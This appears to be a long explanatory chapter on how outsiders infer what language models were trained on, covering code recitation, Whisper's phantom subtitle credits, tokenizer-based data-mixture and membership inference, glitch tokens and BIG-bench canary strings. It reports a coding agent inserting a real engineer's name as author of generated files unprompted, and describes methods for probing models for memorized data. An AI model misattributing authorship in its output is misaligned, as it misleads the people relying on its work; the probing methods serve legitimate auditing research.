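GitHub (2021) measured how often Copilot recited code from its training data during an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. Among 453,780 Python suggestions, an automated search found 473 that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. Removing near-repeats left 185. Of these, 144 were uninteresting because they were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that almost anybody would write the same way. The other 41 were recitations, about one for every 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool.

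GitHub had an obvious interest in reporting a low number, but unlike outside investigators, it had the training data and could count how many files contained each recited passage. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in the training data.

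Any model trained on a reasonable amount of public code would learn the standard GPL notice. As evidence that a developer used a particular GPL project, the notice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since the model would produce it with or without that project. A notice with an author's name is better evidence, and one with a name, a year and an odd remark about the author's old compiler is better still, because few files contain all three.

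The rarer a notice is, the less likely a model is to have memorized it. A model therefore can't reproduce most of the notices that would identify a project, and mostly reproduces ones that are common to many projects. A notice that names a person can still appear in the output if other people have copied the file many times, but the name then identifies the file's author and not the project that the model's developer took it from.

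The starting point also affects how often suggestions match public code. GitHub (2023) wrote that fewer than one percent of Copilot's suggestions did. It almost never saw a match when the user was working in an existing application, and saw far more in empty or nearly empty files. An investigator who starts from an empty file will therefore get more recitation, but most of it will be boilerplate.

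### Comments as fingerprints

Comments in the body of a function are more useful evidence of training data than licence notices. A short loop can be described in English in many ways, even though there may be only one sensible way to code it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested whether similarity to existing code shows that a model was trained on it. They used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the beginnings of 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that had no close match in it, and had it write the rest. Similar code alone did not separate the two groups, because the model occasionally reproduced an unseen function perfectly. But it rarely reproduced an unseen function's comments.

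The researchers then set a standard for similarity so striking that it rules out independent creation. The function must have more than ten lines and a certain number of decision points, the texts must be more than 60 percent similar, and at least one comment must be identical. In the first test 24 functions met the standard, and in a second test of the same size 31 did, all of them from the training data in both tests.

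There were no false positives in 20,000 unseen functions, so by the rule of three the true rate is probably below 0.015 percent. WizardCoder met the standard on 0.275 percent of the functions it had trained on. Even if the false positive rate were 0.015 percent, the likelihood ratio would be about 18. If the odds that the model had trained on the code were 1 to 4 before a match, they would be between 4 and 5 to 1 after it. A match shows that the model saw the code somewhere, but not necessarily in this particular repository, because Xu and colleagues excluded functions with near-duplicates from the unseen group.

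Xu and colleagues applied the standard to 14 models from 2024, using 4,187 functions from widely copied files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met it on 2.01 percent of the functions, GPT-4o on 1.12 percent and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on 0.88 percent. The rates are presumably lower for less widely copied code. When a model produced a match, they asked it which licence applied. GPT-4o was right 74 percent of the time, but 62 percent of the functions in the benchmark had the same licence, Apache 2.0. Of the 25 matches with copyleft code, the models named the right licence for only two. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out answers that identify code as copyleft, but models that guess a common licence would do about as badly. Either way, the licence a model names is poor evidence of where its code came from.

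They also suggest that careful filtering may explain why StarCoder2, whose developers removed copyleft files one by one, produced no copyleft matches. But StarCoder2 had only 13 matches in total. About 6 percent of matches across all 14 models were copyleft, and at that rate a model with 13 matches would have no copyleft matches almost half the time. The result is therefore consistent with effective filtering but only weak evidence for it.

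*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rarely returned copyleft code for a single request, but that the chance may increase as more of the surrounding code in the prompt matches an open-source project. An investigator who pastes in most of a file to get the model to write the last function should count only what the model added as evidence of copying.

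*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a match can be without a comparison. It compares open models with earlier versions saved before the developers trained them on a particular set of code. On one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo 3 32B reproduced 1.6 percent nearly word for word, and the earlier version reproduced 1.2 percent. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so a match would raise the odds that a model was trained on that set from 1:4 to about 1:3. The earlier version probably produced matches because it had seen near-identical code or because the functions were predictable. Across the models and datasets, between 0.3 and 1.0 percent of functions passed a stricter test, in which only the later version produces the match.

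Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had memorized and then rewritten. A coding agent ran the original function and the model's version on ten inputs and checked whether they behaved the same way on at least 80 percent of them. For between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of functions, the model's version passed this test with different text, while the earlier model's version failed. A search for copied text would miss all of these. In one example, the model reproduced the original's hard-coded rules in completely restructured code, while the earlier model produced different rules. An arbitrary rule that reappears in rewritten code is good evidence that the model was trained on the original, but few commercial developers release the earlier versions needed for this comparison.

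### A name in the wrong place

A dispute from November 2025 shows the limits of an author credit as evidence. Joel Reymont used Anthropic's Claude Code to add debugging support to the compiler for the programming language OCaml, and submitted about 13,000 lines. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the new files listed Mark Shinwell of the trading firm Jane Street as an author. When asked about it, Reymont replied, "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in Stein 2025).

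In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, another programmer wrote that Reymont's work seemed to be largely a copy of OxCaml, Jane Street's version of OCaml, and that even the missing features were the same. Shared omissions are often better evidence of copying than shared code, because two programmers may solve a problem the same way when it is the best way, but they have less reason to leave out the same things. Xu and colleagues note that courts also consider whether the same mistakes appear in both works. Reymont had an AI compare his work with OxCaml and reported that it found substantial differences.

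Even if the code does derive from OxCaml, that wouldn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on OxCaml, because a coding agent can open files and may be able to search the web while it works. It could have read OxCaml's code during the session, or copied Shinwell's name from a neighbouring file in the OCaml compiler. The session log would show which files the agent opened. Without that log, or a repeat of the task with the agent cut off from those files, the name is evidence of copying but not of training.

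This problem has become more common since 2021. The first version of Copilot completed the text it was given, whereas today's agents often read other people's files.

### Subtitles for silence

Speech recognizers almost entirely avoid the problem of leading prompts. When nobody is speaking, OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes recordings, sometimes writes "thanks for watching" or a subtitler's credit, such as one for the community of Amara.org, a subtitling site. A silent recording contains no words, so these phrases have to come from the model.

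The likely cause is how subtitles line up with the audio. A speech recognizer learns from short audio clips paired with text. At the end of a video, the speaker has often stopped, but the subtitles may still show a farewell or a credit. With enough such videos, the model learns to associate near-silence with those words. People don't say "subtitles by" aloud, so a credit is particularly good evidence that the training text included subtitle files and not just transcripts made for training.

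"Thanks for watching" suggests online video but doesn't identify the site. YouTube is the obvious guess, though people use the same farewell on many sites and upload copies of each other's videos. A credit naming a subtitling group is more specific, but it only identifies who made the subtitles, not where OpenAI got them.

Press reports in 2024 described OpenAI using Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos as training text for its language models. The reports make it more plausible that the company was willing to use YouTube, but they concern how it used Whisper after training it, so they don't confirm what the stray farewells suggested about Whisper's own training data.

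If Whisper inserted farewells into the silent parts of a million transcripts, a language model trained on those transcripts might learn to produce the farewells too. But real speakers also say "thanks for watching", so the phrase alone would not distinguish Whisper's mistakes from accurate transcripts. A subtitle credit in the middle of a supposed lecture would be stronger evidence of Whisper's mistakes.

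### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in around two dozen scientific papers, although no such technique exists. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for discussing published papers. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found more examples and suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that reads straight across the page would join them.

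Mistranslation is a second possible explanation, and it would account for why most of the papers had authors from Iran. Snoswell et al. (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, note that the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, apparently for this reason. Each explanation is probably right for some of the documents. The early papers also show that the phrase doesn't prove that an author used a chatbot.

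Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by having them complete passages from the 1950s articles. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one passage, the 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 were all the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative, so the phrase was not a rare accident of sampling.

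They then compared what was known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that this worked only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. In effect, they used the artifact to pick one source from a list OpenAI had already published. Without the list, the test would have shown only that GPT-3 had learned the phrase from somewhere.

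The conclusion is reasonable but not certain. GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl and GPT-2 was not, but GPT-3 was also over a hundred times larger. Perhaps GPT-2's data also contained the phrase and the model was too small to retain it. A better comparison would use two models of about the same size, only one of which was trained on Common Crawl. Investigators could also test other pairs of words that face each other across the columns of old articles. If GPT-3 joined those pairs just as readily, it would be good at imitating bad scans in general and might never have seen this one.

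Common Crawl is public, so in principle anyone could search it for the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues say that it runs to millions of gigabytes, which is too much for most researchers to search in full. Searching only for the 1950s articles and the two early Iranian papers would take far less work. Finding the phrase in a crawl from before GPT-3's training would be much stronger evidence than any completion.

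Timing also makes GPT-3 the most informative of the models, because when OpenAI trained it, the phrase had only a few known sources. By 2024 the phrase had appeared in a dozen or more papers, on PubPeer and in a Spanish newspaper, and GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 could have learned it from any of these. Its presence in both models is therefore weak evidence that their developers used the same data. An error is most useful as evidence before anyone writes about it, and since 2025 news stories have covered both this phrase and its use as a tracer.

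Other well-known blunders are weaker evidence of what a model was trained on. Freethink mentions that 404 Media traced Google's advice to put glue on pizza to a joke on Reddit. Google's search summaries draw on freshly retrieved web pages, so the joke may not have been in the model's training data.

### When a model gives another model's name

Some chatbots name a competitor's product when asked what they are. In December 2024, for example, users of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had distilled it from ChatGPT's answers.

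A model that gives a rival model's name as its own may have been trained on that rival's answers. A developer that collects millions of these answers will collect some in which the rival model gives its name. Unless the developer removes them all, the new model learns to give the same name. It would also learn the rival's stock phrases and its way of refusing requests, which are harder to filter than a name.

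The web has been full of chatbot text since late 2022. Users post their conversations, and websites publish generated articles. Snoswell and colleagues mention scientific papers, since retracted, that contained phrases such as "I am an AI language model". A developer that trained only on web pages would pick up many such statements, and most of them would probably name ChatGPT, the most famous chatbot. If the developer then did little to teach the model its own name, "ChatGPT" would be the most likely answer when a user asked the model what it was called. A mistaken name might therefore show only carelessness in post-training.

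The website may also be running the other company's model under a new label, or a hidden instruction may tell the model what to call itself. Running the open weights offline rules out both possibilities.

Outsiders can test the web explanation. If ordinary web text causes a model to give another model's name as its own, other models trained on web pages from the same period should make the same mistake at similar rates, as long as their developers did equally little to teach them a name. A model that makes the mistake much more often needs another explanation. Web text also explains the mistake less well when a model gives an obscure model's name and version number, which few web pages contain, than when it calls itself ChatGPT, the most common model name on the web.

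Similar style is the other common argument for distillation. Models have habits in vocabulary, formatting and the way they open an answer, and a classifier can learn to recognize them. If a classifier can tell which of five chatbots wrote an answer 97 percent of the time, the five have distinct styles. That accuracy doesn't show that a sixth model learned from any of them, because the classifier has to give the sixth model's answers one of its five labels, and one label will usually come out ahead even if the model learned from none of the five.

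To use the resemblance as evidence, an investigator needs models whose training history is public. Some developers say that they trained on another model's answers. WizardCoder's developers, for instance, used Code Alpaca, a published set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated. Suppose the classifier labels most answers "ChatGPT" for 8 out of 10 models that trained on ChatGPT's outputs and for 4 out of 10 that did not. The same result for a disputed model then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, even though the classifier is 97 percent accurate on its original task.

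Even a high ratio wouldn't show who collected the answers. A developer can download a public dataset of chatbot conversations without opening an account with the rival, or train on a model that someone else had already distilled. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Freethink interviewed, expects future datasets to contain more and more machine-written text, which will make style a weaker clue each year. Account logs are much better evidence, because they can show how many requests each account made and whether they look like a systematic attempt to cover every subject. But the logs belong to the company whose model was copied, so outsiders usually have to take its word for what they contain. The logs also record only the collection of answers, so showing that a developer trained on those answers also requires an admission, internal documents or a distinctive error that passed from one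 model to the other.

### Grading a textual trace

An investigator can grade traces like these by asking how rare the phrase is, how many sources contain it, and whether it appears unprompted.

Investigators can measure how rare a phrase is by running the same prompts on models that probably lack the suspected data. If those models also produce the phrase, it is weak evidence, however strange it looks. Investigators should count sources as of the model's training date, and treat copies of one file on five websites as five possible routes into the data. Finally, they remove from the prompt every word that also appears in the phrase, turn off search and file access, and run the prompt again.

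| Trace | Rare in models without the data? | Known sources at the time | Unprompted? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL notice | No | Hundreds of thousands of files | Yes | The data included open-source code |
| Quake function with its constant | Yes | Very many copies | Name partly supplied | The data included this function |
| Subtitle credit over silence | Probably | Many videos and subtitle files | Yes | The data included subtitles |
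| "Vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-3 | Yes, judging by two smaller models | A few | Surrounding text supplied | The data included one of a few documents |
| "I am ChatGPT" | No, for models trained after 2022 | Countless web pages | Only when asked | The data included chatbot text |

The conclusion should be no stronger than the lowest of the three grades supports. Even a phrase that no other model produces can have many sources. If it does, it shows that the developer had the text but not where the text came from. If the phrase disappears when the investigator removes the hints from the prompt, it shouldn't count as a trace of the training data until someone reproduces it without them.

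## Tokenizers, released weights and random samples as evidence of the data mix

A subtitle credit or scanning error in a model's output can show that its training data included some kind of text, but not how much. To estimate proportions, such as the share of code or Chinese, outsiders mostly study the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers often publish it even when they keep the model closed, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. The tokenizer is also a fixed file, so prompts and search tools can't change it as they can a chatbot's answers.

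### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. A program splits a large sample of text into words, and each word into bytes (in English, one byte per letter). It counts how often each pair of adjacent bytes occurs and joins the most common pair into a new token everywhere in the text. It then repeats the counting and joining, treating each new token as a single unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens.

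Suppose the whole sample is "the then the hat that". In the first round, "t" followed by "h" occurs four times and "h" followed by "e" three times, so the program creates the token "th". In the second round, "th" followed by "e" is the most common pair, occurring three times, so the program merges it into "the". The third token is "at", which occurs twice.

The published file lists these joins, called merges, in order, because software has to apply them in that order to split new text. The list "th, the, at" isn't enough to reconstruct the sample, but it shows that no pair in the sample was more common than "t" followed by "h". Each later merge gives the same kind of information about the text after the earlier merges. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Mixture Inference* that the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. Lines rarely end that way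 outside computer code, so the sample must have included a lot of code.

### From merges to proportions

Hayase and colleagues found a way to turn the whole list into estimates. Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from a mix of languages A and B, and an investigator has equally large samples of each. At some step the tokenizer merged a pair that occurs 10 times in the sample of A and 2 times in the sample of B. A rival pair, which it did not merge, occurs 4 times in A and 6 times in B. If a is A's share of the mix, the chosen pair can only have been the commonest if

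10a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 4a + 6(1 − a)

This simplifies to 10a ≥ 4, so A made up at least 40 percent of the mix. Another merge may set an upper limit. If its chosen pair occurs 2 times in A and 9 times in B, and the rival pair occurs 6 times in A and 5 times in B, then a is at most 50 percent. Every merge gives one such inequality for each rival pair, and a tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, so the possible range narrows quickly.

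With more categories, each has its own unknown share αᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The inequality becomes

Σ αᵢ × (count of chosen pair in i) ≥ Σ αᵢ × (count of rival pair in i)

where the investigator counts the pairs after applying all the earlier merges to the samples. Because the samples differ from the developer's text, some of the inequalities will contradict each other. The method therefore allows violations and uses linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to find the shares that make the total violation as small as possible.

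To measure their method's accuracy, Hayase and colleagues built tokenizers from known mixes, 100 for each setting. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language with ten languages, compared with about 12 points for random guessing, and about 0.07 points with ten programming languages. The error rose to about 1.3 points for five kinds of English-language data (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), which are much harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary. Simpler methods, such as assigning each token to the category where it is most frequent, did only slightly better than guessing on this task.

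The errors are probably larger for commercial tokenizers. In the tests, the samples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' data, whereas an outsider has to guess what a developer's web pages or books were like. Using Wikipedia articles in place of web pages in the same ten languages raised the typical error from 0.015 to 1.7 points. The error was also larger, at about 0.9 points, for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, as those of Llama and Gemma do. An error of one or two points is still small enough to tell whether a developer used 3 or 40 percent non-English text.

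### What the commercial tokenizers suggest

Hayase and colleagues applied the method to the tokenizers of well-known models, using 116 categories. Some of their estimates can be compared with what the developers had said:

| Tokenizer released with | Estimated data | Developer's public account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English; 15.4% books | English web pages linked from Reddit |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code; 3.2% non-English text | Text and code |
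| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English text; 7.4% books | More multilingual than earlier models |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code; 17.4% books | Very little |
| GPT-NeoX | 26.3% books; 15.2% code | The Pile, a public dataset, with some parts repeated |
| Llama | 23.1% books | 4.5% books in the model's data |

The language estimates are the most believable because the method separates languages best and because the estimates agree with public accounts. For example, Llama's developers said that its Wikipedia text covered 20 languages in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabets, and the method estimated 0.0 percent for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

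The estimates for books are more doubtful. They range from 7 to 26 percent across all the tokenizers, and GPT-2's is 15.4 percent, although OpenAI had not listed books as a source for that model. OpenAI did report finding some books in the data, so part of the 15.4 percent may be real. But Reddit users may also link to better-edited pages than a general web crawl collects, and if the word frequencies in that prose are closer to those of books, the method would count some of it as books. To test this, researchers could remove every book from a public copy of Reddit-linked pages, build a tokenizer from the rest, and see what share the method still attributes to books.

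### Testing for one dataset

A publisher usually cares more about whether its own website was in the data than about the mix. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to test whether a tokenizer can reveal this. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to measure a test's false positive rate, but retraining a tokenizer takes little compute. Tong and colleagues trained 96 in just over two hours.

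The test relies on rare strings. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why with a simplified model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs at least a certain number of times in the tokenizer's data. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, and a string occurs 300 times on the publisher's website and 900 times in the rest of the data. The string becomes a token only if the website is included, which brings the total to 1,200. If the string occurred 50,000 times elsewhere, it would become a token either way, and if it occurred only 100 times elsewhere, it would miss the threshold either way, so neither case would be evidence about the website. A string that occurs 300 times on the website is informative only if it occurs between 700 and 999 times in the rest of the data.

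An outsider doesn't know these counts, so the usual substitute is to train "shadow" tokenizers on random selections of similar websites, some including the disputed one and some not. Tong and colleagues' best method counts how many of the tokens found only in shadow vocabularies trained with the website also appear in the target vocabulary. Jain and colleagues instead measure how much of the website's text the target tokenizer splits into tokens that few shadow vocabularies contain. They then compare the result with the same measurement for shadow tokenizers trained without the website. They need only 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers, while the older method uses 96.

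Both teams used the same benchmark, which has about 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites, half of them in the target tokenizer's data. By the usual summary measure, the newer method is clearly better. If one picks an included and an excluded website at random, it gives the included one the higher score 87.5 percent of the time for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, against 77.1 percent for the older method. But an accusation needs a low false positive rate, and there the advantage is small or absent. These are the shares of included websites that each method detected while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the excluded ones:

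| Vocabulary size | Tong and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 110,000 | 28.8% | 25.6% |
| 140,000 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 170,000 | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| 200,000 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

If the developer deletes the rarest tokens before publishing the tokenizer, the newer method detects only about 13 to 16 percent of included websites at this false positive rate, compared with 22 to 31 percent for the older one. Jain and colleagues expected this because their score depends most on those tokens.

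A detection rate of 34.6 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent gives a likelihood ratio of about 35, so a positive result would raise the odds that a website was included from 1:4 to almost 9:1. A negative result is much less informative, because the test misses most included websites. Tong and colleagues detected 62.5 percent of websites with 800 to 1,200 pages in the benchmark.

Neither team could check its results on commercial tokenizers, because no developer has published the list of websites used to train one. Based on the benchmark, I expect detection rates to be lower for those tokenizers.

 

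Jain and colleagues deleted every token that occurred fewer than 256 times in the tokenizer's data, which removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. A single mid-sized website could therefore have repeated any one of those strings often enough to get it into the vocabulary. In a commercial tokenizer built from far more text, a string would need far more occurrences to be included, and a small publisher would rarely determine whether it was. The tests also assume that the investigator can collect similar text and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer.

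### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

The main objection to all of these methods is that they reveal the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Developers often build the tokenizer first, from a sample that they may not have chosen to match the model's data. In the clearest example, Llama's developers reported that books made up 4.5 percent of the model's training data, but the estimate for its tokenizer is 23.1 percent. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books because their vocabulary is more standard than the web's. The method may also be biased towards books, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

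Some developers take all or part of their tokenizer from another company. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 new ones, so an investigator who analysed the whole list would mostly be studying OpenAI's data. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the additions, and estimated that 48.5 percent of the text they were learned from was non-English. Tong and colleagues report that ChatGLM, a Chinese model, also uses OpenAI's tokenizer. An investigator should therefore first compare the merge list with those of earlier tokenizers.

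The objection is weaker when the developer says it built the tokenizer from the model's training data or a random sample of it. Without such a statement, a tokenizer can show what text its builder had and roughly in what proportions, but the proportions in the model's training data remain a guess.

### Glitch tokens

Some tokens show directly that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which share a vocabulary, produced strange outputs when given certain tokens. The most famous was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that GPT-3 often couldn't repeat and replaced with an unrelated word.

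The cause is how a model represents tokens. It has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it learns what a token means only if the token appears in its training text. The username must have occurred very often in the tokenizer's data to become a single token. If the model then hardly ever saw it in training, its embedding would have stayed close to meaningless. Researchers call these glitch tokens. They are good evidence that the tokenizer's data included Reddit pages and that the model's training data contained few of the pages where those usernames were common.

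OpenAI introduced o200k, a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Chinese speakers soon noticed that many of its longer Chinese tokens were advertising phrases from pornography and gambling websites. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label the Chinese tokens with more than two characters. The panel counted 219 tokens for adult content and 459 for online gambling. The paper gives their share of the long Chinese tokens as "more than 23%" in one place, but its figures in another add up to 41 percent. The researchers' automatic detector found only 17 polluted tokens of any kind in DeepSeek's vocabulary and 48 in Qwen's, and the panel found none in GPT-4's.

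GPT-4o could repeat 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens on request, but only 54 percent of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary split the same phrases into several ordinary tokens, repeated all of them, so the phrases themselves were not too difficult to repeat.

A polluted token can enter the vocabulary even if only a small share of the pages were spam. In a public web dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a page from a Chinese news site that had mostly normal content but repeated one gambling phrase 67 times at the top and bottom. Byte-pair encoding counts total occurrences, regardless of how many pages they come from, so a few thousand such pages could have the same effect as a much larger number of pages that use a phrase once.

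### Using one model's weights to question another

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use essentially the same vocabulary as GPT-5, so their weights can help outsiders choose what to ask the closed model. In September 2025 a researcher used the weights to look for strings that GPT-5 had seen in training, which the short data statement for gpt-oss does not identify.

The researcher computed the length, or norm, of every embedding in gpt-oss (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Training usually shrinks weights slightly at each step, so unused tokens should have short embeddings, and a group of tokens did have short ones. The English tokens with the longest embeddings included "accordingly", "code" and "description", which are common in text about reasoning and programming. The non-English tokens with the longest embeddings included Chinese adult and gambling phrases and words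 in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. The researcher did not establish why such rare tokens had long embeddings.

GPT-5 handled some of these tokens oddly. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. This suggests that the model had learned roughly what the token meant.

The main test used the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. The researcher asked three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to translate each token into English and name its language, four times per model. A model receives a token as a number, not as characters, so it can translate the token correctly only if it learned the meaning in training. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, which showed that the phrases could be translated.

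The full GPT-5 model was right all four times for 18 of the 49 rows in the published results, and wrong all four times for 19. It sometimes recognized a phrase meaning roughly "watch explicit videos for free", though it understated its meaning. One gambling phrase appears in two rows, with two or three correct answers in one and none in the other. Unless the rows are for two different tokens, such as one with a leading space, four questions per token give quite noisy results.

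The test is good evidence that GPT-5's training data contained the strings it translated reliably. The evidence would be stronger with a control for lucky guesses, such as tokens that the model certainly never saw. Claude can't be that control because it has a different vocabulary. The researcher also concluded that the unrecognized strings were unlikely to have been in the data. That conclusion is too strong, because a model may see a string a few times without learning to translate it.

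The strings may have come from GitHub, which hosts spam pages as well as lists of words for moderators to block. The recognized phrases tended to have more search hits there, and across the tokens, the number of hits had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of correct answers. This accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, and the researcher acknowledged that phrases common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too. If OpenAI did take the strings from GitHub, the model may have learned them from block lists without ever seeing a page from an adult website. A fairer test would compare phrases that are equally common on the web as a whole but differ in how often they appear on GitHub.

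### Estimating how often a token occurred

A token's position in the vocabulary also gives a rough idea of its frequency, since byte-pair encoding creates common tokens first. On logarithmic scales, frequency falls roughly along a straight line as position increases. Zhang and colleagues fitted this line to public datasets and used it to estimate how much of the Chinese text in another public dataset, mC4, was polluted. Their estimate was 3.13 percent and the true figure was 2.14 percent, so the estimate had the right order of magnitude but was too high by almost half.

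They then applied it to GPT-4o, using the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token 185,946. In one passage they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of the training data, and in another, 0.5 percent of its Chinese part. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5 percent and trained a new tokenizer, in which the name became token 181,497. That is close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, but it would support the estimate only if the rest of OpenAI's data resembled the Pile, which nobody outside the company knows. Their claim that the name occurred about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" is harder to accept, because that word is token 188,633 and the fitted line gives it almost the same frequency as the name.

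A newer method aims to estimate the frequency of any token. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, fit several lines instead of one, to capture the spread of frequencies at each position, and average them according to how many known tokens lie nearby. They report mean relative errors as low as 3.00 percent for tokens and 3.08 percent for whole categories. The average error ranged from 8 to 24 percent when they fitted the lines to a single kind of text, such as web pages or code, and tested on a mix of four kinds.

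The estimate depends only on a token's position, so two neighbouring tokens get nearly the same estimate even if one was much more common. The method is therefore more useful for estimating totals over many tokens, where such errors can cancel out, than for supporting a claim about one name. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's.

### Sampling with no prompt

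An investigator can get around that objection by sampling from the model itself. If the prompt is only the marker that starts a document, the model's learned probabilities determine what kind of document it writes. Training pushes the model to match the probabilities in its data, so a model that had learned them perfectly would start a news article about as often as news articles appeared among its training documents.

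Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used this idea to fill gaps in a database of 92 open models, many of which lacked details about their training data. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model and had GPT-4o mini sort them into categories. The classifier agreed with a human annotator on 86 percent of the 258 documents checked. Some of the texts suggest what kind of data the model was trained on. For example, Qwen2-72B produced a multiple-choice exercise about cinema tickets, and OPT-6.7B produced an exchange about dogs in the style of a Reddit thread.

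To validate the method, Liu and colleagues took models trained on three public datasets and compared the share of each category in the generated texts with its share in the data:

| Category | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Web | 0.917 |
| Reference works | 0.832 |
| Academic | 0.824 |
| Code | 0.679 |
| Books | 0.374 |

These correlations are encouraging for everything except books, but they rest on only three different data mixes, because models trained on the same dataset share the same true proportions. A high correlation also doesn't mean the percentages are accurate. If every model wrote twice as much code as its data contained, the correlation could still be perfect.

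Random samples may represent books poorly because books are long. Suppose books make up 10 percent of the words in a dataset, with 100,000 words each, and the rest is web pages of 500 words. Only about one document in 1,800 is then a book, and 10,000 samples would include five or six. Cutting long documents into pieces for training would change this number, but outsiders seldom know whether developers did so.

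Random sampling also works best on base models, which have had no post-training. A chat model has learned to write like an assistant, and many commercial interfaces don't accept an empty prompt. For an open base model such as the original Llama, an investigator could use random samples to check the estimates from the tokenizer. The samples would help least with the largest known disagreement, over whether books made up 4.5 or 23.1 percent of the data, because sampling measures books less accurately than any other category.

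## Canary strings and other tests for benchmark contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare models. If a model trained on those questions or answers, it can score well by remembering them. Researchers call this contamination. Testing for it usually means finding out whether one small file was in the training data, which an estimate of the data mix can't show.

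*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways benchmark questions get into training data. A crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Examples written for post-training may closely resemble the questions, or a developer may add the test on purpose to raise the score. Some benchmark makers expected contamination and put a marker in their files before publishing them.

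### The BIG-bench canary string

BIG-bench is a large collection of test tasks from 2022. Every file contains the same canary string, a long identifier that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training. The identifier has 122 random bits, so it has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, far too many to guess. Even a fragment is strong evidence, because a guess would get ten hexadecimal digits in a row right only about once in a trillion tries. A model can't work out the string from knowledge of English or mathematics, so any model that produces it must have been given it, either in training or during the conversation.

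The blog note *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have produced the canary string. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus and two models from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another forum user got the string from Llama 3.1 405B in three prompts, none of which contained any part of it. That user had started on Meta's own site but left when it ran a web search, which could have supplied the string. Given the same prompts, GPT-4o mini made up a much shorter string.

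Nobody seems to have published a sighting in a model released in 2026. Filters may have improved, or people may have stopped checking.

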